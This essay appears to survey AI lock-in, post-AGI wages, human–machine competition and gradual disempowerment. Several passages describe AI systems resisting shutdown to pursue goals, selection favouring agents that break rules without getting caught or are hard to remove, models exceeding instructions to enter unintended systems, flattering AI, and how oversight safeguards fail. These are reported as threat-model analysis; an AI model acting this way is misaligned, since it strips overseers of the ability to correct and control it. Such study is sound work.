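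In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson extends this point to government. Legal systems become more tangled over time, older firms tend to grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. He also cites a 2023 study that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. If a world government decayed in the same way, its risk of collapse would rise with each term, and it would never reach escape velocity.

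The proposals in *AGI and Lock-in* answer part of this objection. An institution that kept its original AI could go back to it, whereas an ageing empire could not bring back its founders. But Hanson attributes software decay partly to changes in the software's surroundings, such as new hardware and new demands from customers, and restoring the original AI would not reverse such changes. An institution could avoid this problem by keeping the world the same, so decay, like value drift, is a greater threat to a civilisation that wants to keep growing than to one willing to stagnate. A decaying government might also last a long time if it had already eliminated every rival that could replace it.

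MacAskill wants humanity to spend a long period thinking about its values before doing anything permanent, and to limit competition in the meantime so that the strongest ideology does not simply win. Hanson also objects to this proposal, because any central power strong enough to enforce it could itself fix the world's values permanently. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent something worse. Neither of them shows how to create a power that could protect the debate without also being able to end it.

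Hanson used to think a world government would be too incompetent to last, but he has since become more worried about one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a government run by futarchy, his proposal that people choose goals and let betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. Such a government might be competent enough to prevent rivals from arising, and if its goals were bad, it could pursue them very effectively. His doubts about permanent rule therefore depend partly on governments staying as incompetent as they are now.

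*Weak point in “most important century”* (Karnofsky, 2021) argues that competition between societies is the hardest source of change to remove. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believes this could be the most important century in history, but calls his earlier case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could eliminate death, natural disasters and most of the disorder that limits governments today, but governments could still attack one another. Competition might end if the first country to automate research gained a lead of several centuries, if the major powers divided up space between them, or if settlements were easy to defend. He does not know whether any of these will happen, and is "far from confident" in his reasoning overall.

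Even if competition continued, the future might still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings could come to fill most of the galaxy. This would count as lock-in even though nobody had chosen it, because far fewer futures would remain likely. It would also support Hanson's point that competition can settle a civilisation's values as well as keep them changing. People might need to prevent both permanent rule and unlimited competition to keep the future open.

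In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors conceded that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in, but he still thought there was a real chance that one institution would dominate, that the rivals would agree on a permanent compromise, or that each would make itself stable. Hanson's remaining objection, that even a world government would meet competing aliens in about a billion years, matters only for the longest timescales. A regime that lasted a million years would have ruled for about 200 times as long as writing has existed.

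### From possible to likely

Both Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* argue that if lock-in is possible, it becomes likely given enough time. A society that is open to change could make itself permanent in any generation, and after that it could not go back. A 1% chance of lock-in each century would mean a 63% chance within 10,000 years. The argument assumes that the chance does not fall steadily towards zero. If people found a way to keep it close to zero forever, they would have made at least one feature of their society permanent.

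But the argument gives no reason to expect that anyone will soon have both the means and the motive for lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that one motive could be survival, because AGI might speed up history so much that leaders would face several lifetimes' worth of wars and upheavals in one. They might build very stable institutions to get through this, and could then extend them at little extra cost. The authors think disagreement between powerful groups would be a bigger obstacle than expense.

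In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will be settled this century, mostly by events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, the variance is 2,500. If events this century moved the chance of its being worth 100 to either 79% or 21%, the variance would fall by about a third. So on MacAskill's estimate, this century will matter a great deal but leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

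The estimate is his personal judgment, not the output of a model. It assumes that AGI will arrive this century, that rapid technological progress will follow, and that powerful people will try to keep what they have. Only the last assumption has strong historical support. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should put the figure below a third but above zero, because a government could replace its soldiers with loyal machines even if AI improved slowly.

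## Competition for work

Employers other than armies might also prefer machines to people, and most adults live mainly on what they or a relative earn. Economists have an old reason to think people might still make a living even if machines were better at every job. Since David Ricardo wrote about foreign trade in 1817, they have taught that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything.

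### Trade with a better machine

Suppose that in an hour a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals, and a machine can write 100 reports or cook 40 meals. The machine is better at both. But each meal the machine cooks means 2.5 fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only half a report fewer. The producer that gives up the least of other goods to make something has a comparative advantage in it, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking.

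Both sides gain if the person cooks and they trade one meal for one report. An hour of cooking gets the person 2 reports, when they could have written only 1 in that time. The machine's owner gets 2 meals for 2 reports, when the machine would have had to give up 5 reports to cook them. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a popular version of this hope, in which AGI is as far above people as people are above ants and still trades with them because it has better uses for its own time.

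The hope depends on machine time staying scarce. If there is only one machine, it could have written 100 reports in each hour it spends cooking. But if anyone can run another machine for $1 an hour, an owner who wants meals will add a machine. A meal then costs 2.5 cents to make, so a person who cooks two meals an hour can earn at most 5 cents an hour. The person would still do better selling meals than writing reports, since a report would earn only 1 cent.

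In general, a person can earn at most

c × h/m

an hour, where c is the hourly cost of a machine, and h and m are what the person and the machine produce in an hour at the task where the person compares best. Here h/m is 2/40, or a twentieth. If a machine cost $400 an hour to run, the person could earn up to $20.

Whether a wage of 5 cents an hour is a disaster depends on what it buys. An hour's pay still buys two meals, or five reports, whereas the person could once write only one report in that time. But if a room costs $5 a night because data centres compete for the land, the person would have to cook for 100 hours to pay for one night.

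The low wage follows from three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: people can build machines without limit, machines can fully substitute for people, and nobody pays extra for a human. A shortage of chips or electricity would make machine time more expensive and raise the wage with it. If some tasks still required people, those tasks would limit total output, and the people who did them might earn a great deal. AGI could not replace a cook, for example, without capable robots. Some diners might also pay more for a meal cooked by a person, as people already do for handmade pottery.

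### Models of wages after AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what would happen to wages on the way to full automation. They divide work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognising a facial expression, and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. Only people can do the rest, and production needs every task. In this model, new occupations don't protect workers from automation, because they only combine old tasks in new ways. Writing instructions for AI is a new job, for example, but it combines tasks that people did long before AI existed, such as defining a goal and judging a piece of text.

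Automation raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in machinery helps workers as long as there are tasks that machines cannot do, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. If it doesn't, workers can lose out even before machines can do every task. In the simulations, the economy starts with 4.6 units of machinery per worker, and machines can do 61% of tasks. If the amount of machinery never grew, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. There would then be more workers than the remaining tasks needed, and the surplus would have to compete with machines.

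| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

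The bout of automation is closest to AGI as defined here, because AI might quickly take over cognitive work while much manual work remained hard to automate.

With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.4 units of output a year to 0.5, the same as a unit of machinery earns. Output eventually grows by 18% a year while the wage stays at 0.5, so labour's share of income, which starts at 66%, ends up halving about every four years.

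If there are always harder tasks left for people, wages depend on the speed of automation. With the same parameters, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 9%, investment cannot keep up and wages grow more slowly, and above 18% they collapse. Wages can therefore fall even if full automation never comes (*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, 2024).

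The outlook for workers is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such a resource earns 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario, and labour stopped being scarce after 25 years. Automated research would help workers, because new inventions would raise what labour earns along with everything else.

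Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about the economy's long run. He assumes that computers can do any work, including physical work, with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates the bottleneck work that growth requires from supplementary work that growth can do without. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while literature and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but only because people do it too cheaply to be worth replacing.

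Restrepo notes that Ricardo's theory allows for this, although it seems to conflict with the theory's suggestion that people and machines should specialise, because a country much larger than its trading partner may make both goods and so set their relative price. For example, suppose people did all the cooking and machines wrote all the reports. As machines multiplied, the number of reports would grow, but the number of meals would not. Moving some machines into the kitchen would soon be profitable, and a meal would then be worth what it cost a machine to make.

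In the long run, a worker in Restrepo's model earns the value of the computing power that they save, just as the cook earned a twentieth of the cost of a machine-hour. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, since computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. The share can be at most

H/(Q + H)

where H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone, and Q is the computing power of all the world's machines. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and all of today's computers at about 10^21. On these figures, eight billion brains still exceed the computers at least 8,000 times over. Computing power would have to double between 13 and 23 times before the formula forced labour's share below a half, although better software would bring that point closer by reducing the computing power needed to replace each person.

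Restrepo also finds that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so employers would have to offer them at least as much. This holds for the five-cent cook, whose hour of work still produces two meals, but not for Korinek and Suh's workers, who would need to take machinery with them after its price has gone up. Originally, a worker with 4.6 units of machinery produced 2.1 units of output a year. After full automation, each unit of machinery can earn 0.5 elsewhere, so renting 4.6 units would cost 2.3, which is more than the worker produces and leaves nothing for wages.

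Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if workers need scarce resources other than computing power, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. Nearly every worker uses tools, buildings or land that someone else could use for another purpose, so his guarantee is unlikely to hold in full. It also applies only to workers as a group, so translators could lose most of their income while plumbers' wages rose.

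Partial automation is much less threatening to workers, who can earn more from a smaller share of a larger income. For example, 50% of 130 is more than 60% of 100. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows why this may not last. In its model, the expansion of AI reduces labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1, but wages still rise unless the elasticity is also above a second, higher threshold. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, which is above both thresholds. Past wage growth under partial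 automation is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to wages if machines could replace people completely.

### The comparison with horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors and lorries arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and stabling. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel-winning economist, suggested in the early 1980s that machines might displace human workers in the same way. Comparative advantage does not rule this out, because it guarantees that workers have something to sell but not that they will earn enough to live on.

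Being more versatile than horses offers people little protection against AGI, which could by definition learn new cognitive jobs as well as they could. Versatility is a common reply to the comparison with horses, and it explains a good deal about the past, when farm workers' children went into factories and their grandchildren went into offices.

It matters much more that people own homes, land, pensions and shares, whereas a horse owned nothing and its owner decided whether to keep it. A retired couple whose pension fund had invested in chip makers could gain from the same machines that put their daughter out of work. Restrepo argues that even if scarce land did push wages down, the total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land too. But that income would be shared very unevenly. Someone who rents a flat and has no savings owns little besides their ability to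 work, so the comparison with horses fits them better than it fits their landlord.

People can also vote, so in a democracy, workers who lost their wages could support taxes on the owners of machines, or laws that reserved certain jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Most horses in America today do similar work, carrying riders for pleasure or sport.

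### The employment evidence of 2026

By 2026, AI had not caused a general loss of jobs in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the occupations most exposed to AI.

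Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15% in the data to July 2025. It grew mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly automates tasks, while employment was steady or rising in jobs where it mostly helps people do them.

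The 19% is the gap between two groups, not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a warehouse job instead, this widens the gap twice, because employment falls in one group and rises in the other.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The evidence for AI as the cause is that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs, and kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and the trends in the two groups had already differed at times before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice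 of method.

Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or made more people leave or lose their jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The study used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 to compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers under 30, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI seemed more likely to replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but that rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also mentioned American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration,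 which make any effect of AI hard to isolate.

The American and Canadian results are easier to reconcile than they look. Neither study found a wave of dismissals. The Canadian figures for young people cover ages 15 to 29, so teenagers working in shops could hide a fall among recent graduates. Other Canadian evidence is closer to the American pattern. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more difficulty getting work in highly exposed occupations, but that people left or lost jobs at similar rates regardless of exposure. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is rather early for AI to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year.

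Both studies cover years in which AI took over parts of jobs and people still had to direct and check it, so neither settles what full substitution would do. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise a little before they collapse, so healthy figures today could be followed by either a collapse or lasting growth. If AI could do every job, comparing more and less exposed workers would also become useless, because no unexposed group would be left.

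The gap among young workers also does not prove that one will open among older workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is best at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced staff rely more on what they learned through practice. Narayanan expects future jobs to be radically different, but he doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right, since firms usually take years to adopt a technology, but slow adoption would only delay the fall in the cook's wage.

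### What would be hard to undo

Lost income would be the easiest part to restore, because the economy as a whole would be richer. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, workers lose about 0.9 units a year. A 39% tax on the earnings of the starting stock of machinery would make up for this, and a 4% tax would be enough if there were ten times as much machinery. This assumes the tax would not discourage investment or lead owners to move their machines abroad.

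Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Alaska has done something similar with its oil money since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because of a budget crisis. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away, though the poorest might have to sell them. Redistribution between countries would be even harder. If AI took over the work of call centres in the Philippines, the profits might go to companies that the Philippine government could not tax.

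Returning to human labour would be much harder than replacing lost income. At the cook's old wage of $20 an hour, each meal would cost $10 in labour, 400 times the machine's 2.5 cents. A restaurant that went back to human cooks on its own would soon lose most of its customers. A government could require every restaurant to use human cooks, but Korinek and Suh find that holding back automation means giving up a growing fraction of output, so the policy would become harder to defend each year.

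Skills could disappear as well. If firms stopped hiring beginner accountants, there would be few experienced ones thirty years later. If AI is causing the fall in entry-level hiring, the fall is therefore more worrying than its size suggests. A country could train a new generation, perhaps with AI as the teacher, but that would take years, and the country would need a reason to pay for it.

No tax could give people back the knowledge that others depend on their work. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that nobody would miss them in a world with AGI. Strikes would then achieve nothing, and people would have to rely on their property rights and votes without being able to defend them by refusing to work.

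## Competition for resources and control

People whose work nobody needed could still own land and vote, but a title deed protects its owner only if courts and police enforce it. Tivy argues that this protection would not last. His case has three premises:

1. People dominate the Earth because they are better than any other species at organised general intelligence, the ability to learn, plan and work together on almost any problem.
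2. AGI systems would become better at this than people.
3. Power goes to whoever has the decisive capability.

If all three are true, he concludes, machines will replace people.

Tivy supports the premise about AGI by describing an industry that would need neither human workers nor breathable air. AGI systems would direct robots that mine, run factories and build more robots. Companies would help create this industry because it would be profitable. People would eventually have only unproductive roles, such as owning property, collecting benefits or taking legal responsibility.

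Tivy calls people in this position a "vestigial class". He thinks they could keep their comforts only if they remained stronger than the machines or if the machines wanted them to. They might try to stay stronger by using some AI systems to control others, but like a ruler who relies on mercenaries, they would be safe only until those systems noticed their own power. He also doubts that engineers could reliably give machines the right goals. Engineers usually make a technology safe by switching off whatever fails and trying again, and a machine that outsmarted them might not let them switch it off.

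History only partly supports the premise about power. English landowners lost much of their political power to industrialists in the 19th century, but many of their descendants still own the land. Retired people produce little, yet in most rich countries they have pensions, votes and police protection. Younger people support them partly out of affection and partly because they expect to be old too. Machines would have neither reason to support people unless people built one into them. These historical exceptions depend on ties between the strong and the weak that might not exist between machines and people.

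### The gorilla comparison

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. This does them little good, because they survive only where people allow it. He calls the danger that people could end up in the same position the "gorilla problem". The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

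Much of the harm to gorillas was a side effect of people clearing forests for farms and timber. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, but only because people decided to protect them.

Gorillas did not design humans, whereas people would design these machines, but Russell argues that designers can easily choose the wrong goal. Suppose a company tells a very capable machine to maximise profit. The machine would make no profit if it were switched off, so it would have a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that machines will not want to preserve themselves unless people build that wish into them. Russell replies that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to preserve itself.

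His reply is weaker for a machine whose goals include stopping when told to. Russell himself thinks people can overcome the risks if engineers stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. The gorilla comparison therefore shows what could happen if people created something more intelligent than themselves that did not care about them, but not that they will create such a thing.

### Natural selection among AI systems

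Even if most developers chose good goals, competition might favour those who did not. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection can occur without genes, in any population where members differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster rivals, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems meet them too, because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones and imitate whatever sells.

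Hendrycks fears that selection will favour selfish AI systems. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. An agent that is hard to remove will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

A small advantage can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of agents are reckless, and they multiply by 20% more than careful agents in each round of copying. After n rounds, the number of reckless agents for each careful one is

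(1/99) × 1.2^n

Reckless agents make up about half the population after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. People take decades to produce a new generation, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually do so in minutes.

Selection can also favor careful agents. If fines and lost customers made reckless agents multiply 20% less than careful ones in each round, the reckless share would fall from half the population to about a tenth in ten rounds. The outcome depends on what buyers and regulators reward. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could stop the process, but he expects competition between companies and between armed forces to make it difficult.

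His definition of selfishness is also very broad. It covers behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, with or without intent, so an AI or even a cash machine that takes someone's job can count as selfish. Companies will almost certainly copy the systems that sell best, but they would copy systems that resist their owners only if those systems remained more profitable than obedient ones after the owners had paid for the damage.

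### A model of competition

Tivy borrows a word from ecology when he says that AGI would take over humanity's "niche". The underlying idea is competitive exclusion, the principle that two species living on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes, and one died out. When he paired the species that had died out with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived.

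The standard model of such contests comes from the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked separately in the 1920s. For H humans and M machines, it is

dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + αM)/K_H)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + βH)/K_M)

K_H is the carrying capacity for humans, the number that could live if there were no machines, and K_M is the carrying capacity for machines. Their growth rates are r_H and r_M. The overlap α is how much of the human resource one machine uses relative to one human, and β is how much of the machine resource one human uses relative to one machine. If α and β were zero, each population would follow the logistic curve that describes the spread of a rumour.

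Suppose the carrying capacity is 100 for humans and 1,000 for machines, and humans have almost no effect on machines, so the machines grow to 1,000. If each machine uses 5% as much of the resource humans need as a human does, the machines together use enough to support 50 humans, which leaves enough for 50 humans. If each uses 20%, the machines would use enough to support 200 humans, but the resource can support only 100, so humans die out.

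In general, machines exclude humans if

α > K_H/K_M and β < K_M/K_H

which here means that α is above 0.1 and β is below 10. Both survive if α is below 0.1 and β is below 10. The table shows how the outcome changes with the overlap.

| Effect of one machine on humans (α) | Effect of one human on machines (β) | Humans in the end | Machines in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 53 | 947 |
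| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 100 or 0 | 0 or 1,000 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 150 | 1,000 |

When α is 0.2 and β is 20, either side can exclude the other if it starts out strong enough. A full population of 100 humans could keep out the first few machines, but might lose if it let them multiply before resisting. If α is negative, machines add to what humans can use, for example by growing more food.

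The model also explains competitive exclusion. If humans and machines lived on the same resource in the same way, and one human used as much of it as five machines, β would be 5 and α would be one fifth, so α × β would be 1. Both sides can survive only if α × β is less than 1, so one of them would die out.

Growth rates do not appear in the condition for exclusion. When machines are bound to exclude humans, faster growth only makes it happen sooner, which fits Tivy's remark that his scenario could play out slowly or quickly. The machines' carrying capacity matters much more. An overlap of 5% leaves room for humans when there are 1,000 machines, but not when there are more than 2,000. If the machine economy kept growing, people would have to keep reducing the overlap to survive.

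### Where the ecological comparison fails

People design the machines, so they can influence the numbers that the model treats as fixed. A data centre in a desert with its own solar panels takes little that people need, while one that draws on a town's river takes more. Machines could also increase the human carrying capacity, as wheat has. People grow wheat on more than 200 million hectares because they find it useful, and it has allowed the human population to grow much larger.

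People can also choose machines' goals. The model assumes that each population grows until it runs out of resources, but those goals need not include making more machines. Hendrycks would reply that machines built to expand would crowd out the rest. That is a good reason to restrict such machines, but it does not show that restrictions must fail.

Law and property rights also affect this competition. Unlike a species, which takes whatever it can reach, the owner of a data centre has to buy land and electricity. A farmer can refuse to sell a field, and a government can reserve water for homes. But a company that can outbid households for electricity may leave them short without breaking any law. The model is therefore useful as a warning about machines that multiply freely, but it matters more whether people would keep enough control to stop them.

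### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no machine rebelled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this kind of danger a systemic risk, one that nobody intends and that arises from how AI fits into the rest of society.

The theory begins with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they cannot neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

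About 60% of American GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so people do most of the producing and most of what is produced is for them. If AI took over the work and wages fell, companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted. Managers would lose influence too, because a firm that waited for a person to check every decision would fall behind one that let AI decide. People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford basics such as land, energy or food.

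Cultural ideas have always needed people to pass them on. The Shakers, an American religious group that required celibacy, have almost disappeared. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulated, an idea could spread even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, some of these entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now prompt similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

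Individuals could contribute to the change through their everyday work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, considers the possibility that work done by teams of people and AI would displace work done by people alone if the teams were more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well.

Rulers have had to educate people and share power with them because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police could be in the same position. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

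Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a payment to every citizen. The state gains power over its citizens because they now depend on it for income and it no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their gains on lobbying and advertising. Each step could be a sensible response to competition, so there might be no obvious moment to stop.

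### Criticisms and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the process would probably concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. If wages disappeared, income would go to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems could earn wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

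Supporters of the theory reply that owning something is not the same as controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has no say in how the government spends them. An AI that served a ministry might likewise protect the ministry's interests over the minister's.

The example is weaker evidence for a quiet loss of power than it seems. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his power and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Powerful people usually notice threats to their position and fight back. A shareholder who can dismiss the managers is also in a stronger position than a king who only signs documents. Still, most people are not powerful shareholders, and Davidson accepts that they could lose nearly all their influence.

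The dispute about culture is similar. Davidson expects people to remain the main customers for books, films and companionship, so AI would still have to please them. But whoever produces most of the culture can influence what people want. Davidson thinks people would see addictive products harming others and copy those who were doing well. This happened with smoking, but it took decades after researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950.

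Davidson also objects to treating every handover of control as a loss. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control to get what they want. Delegating decisions to AI could be equally sensible if it served people well, though people might not be able to replace the AI the way a patient can choose another surgeon next time.

Davidson has also tried to build the strongest version of the theory. In it, about 20 leading companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their models for particular customers. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. People who insist on truthful AI lose ground because they are slower to hand over decisions, and popular beliefs shift to justify handing over more. This scenario requires AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. He doubts this would last, because millions of AIs working as researchers would probably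 either correct the fault or be so badly misaligned that they hid it.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique from August 2026, objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feared losing their influence would organise, protest and demand new laws, perhaps before the technology arrived, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a healthy bank. This makes a smooth decline unlikely. But strikes and protests would lose force once machines did the work and the policing, so resistance would have its best chance early on, when the damage was hardest to see.

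The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If they don't, society may be less able to notice and correct a further decline. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, but their remedies depend on working institutions. These include tracking the share of major business decisions that AI makes, requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues admit that companies would try to evade costly rules, and that a country acting alone might fall behind.

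### The case for continued human control

A conflict between humans and machines would not necessarily have two united sides. An AI that negotiates for a tenant and one that negotiates for the landlord have opposing tasks, and neither has an obvious reason to help the other against people. But people are also divided, and rival countries might each give their own machines more power to beat the other.

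AI systems also have owners, and they run in physical data centres that need electricity and staff. An owner can limit what a system spends, record what it does, require a person to approve large payments and use another company's model to check its work. Banks apply similar rules to traders who understand the markets far better than the directors do. In some ways software is easier to control than a trader, because engineers can test a copy thousands of times and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong.

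These safeguards can fail through ordinary neglect. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after it let one trader, Nick Leeson, also run the office that was supposed to record and check his trades. Competition could lead companies to take similar shortcuts with AI. A model used as a checker may also share the faults of the model it checks. Incidents that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 show that models sometimes go beyond their instructions and enter real computer systems that their developers did not mean them to access.

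Ordinary safeguards are therefore strong evidence that people need not lose control, but weaker evidence that they will keep it. They work best while AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, because an owner can then cut off a system that misbehaves.

### The premise that matters most

Tivy's argument depends most on his premise about power. Someone could agree that people dominate through intelligence and that AGI will have more of it, yet still expect AGI to remain property. Tivy's conclusion follows only if machines also control what people use to enforce their claims, above all weapons, energy and the factories that make machines. If people kept control of these, a brilliant machine would be in much the same position as the bank's trader.

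Whether the loss would be irreversible depends on who had taken control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A government that let AI run its tax office could probably regain control, because it could train new staff within a few years. A small group of people who controlled the machines could give power back but might never choose to. If the machines themselves were in control, people would have to persuade or defeat them. Grey and Segerie add that people could not learn from such a catastrophe and do better next time, as they can after a plane crash.

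Tivy thinks people must choose before anyone deploys advanced AGI, because nothing they did afterwards could save them. The point of no return would probably come later, when machines could maintain their own power stations, factories and defences without people, and people could no longer maintain theirs without machines. Until then, people could withdraw their cooperation, although each new task they handed over would make that harder.

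## What a theory of intelligence could settle

Whether machines could reach that point depends on how far their abilities can exceed people's and what that advantage would let them do. Tivy expects a decisive advantage, but admits that the field has no concrete theory of general intelligence. Physicists had a theory to work from when they faced an earlier fear of irreversible disaster. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

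Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out when they tested the first bomb in July 1945, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report a year later.

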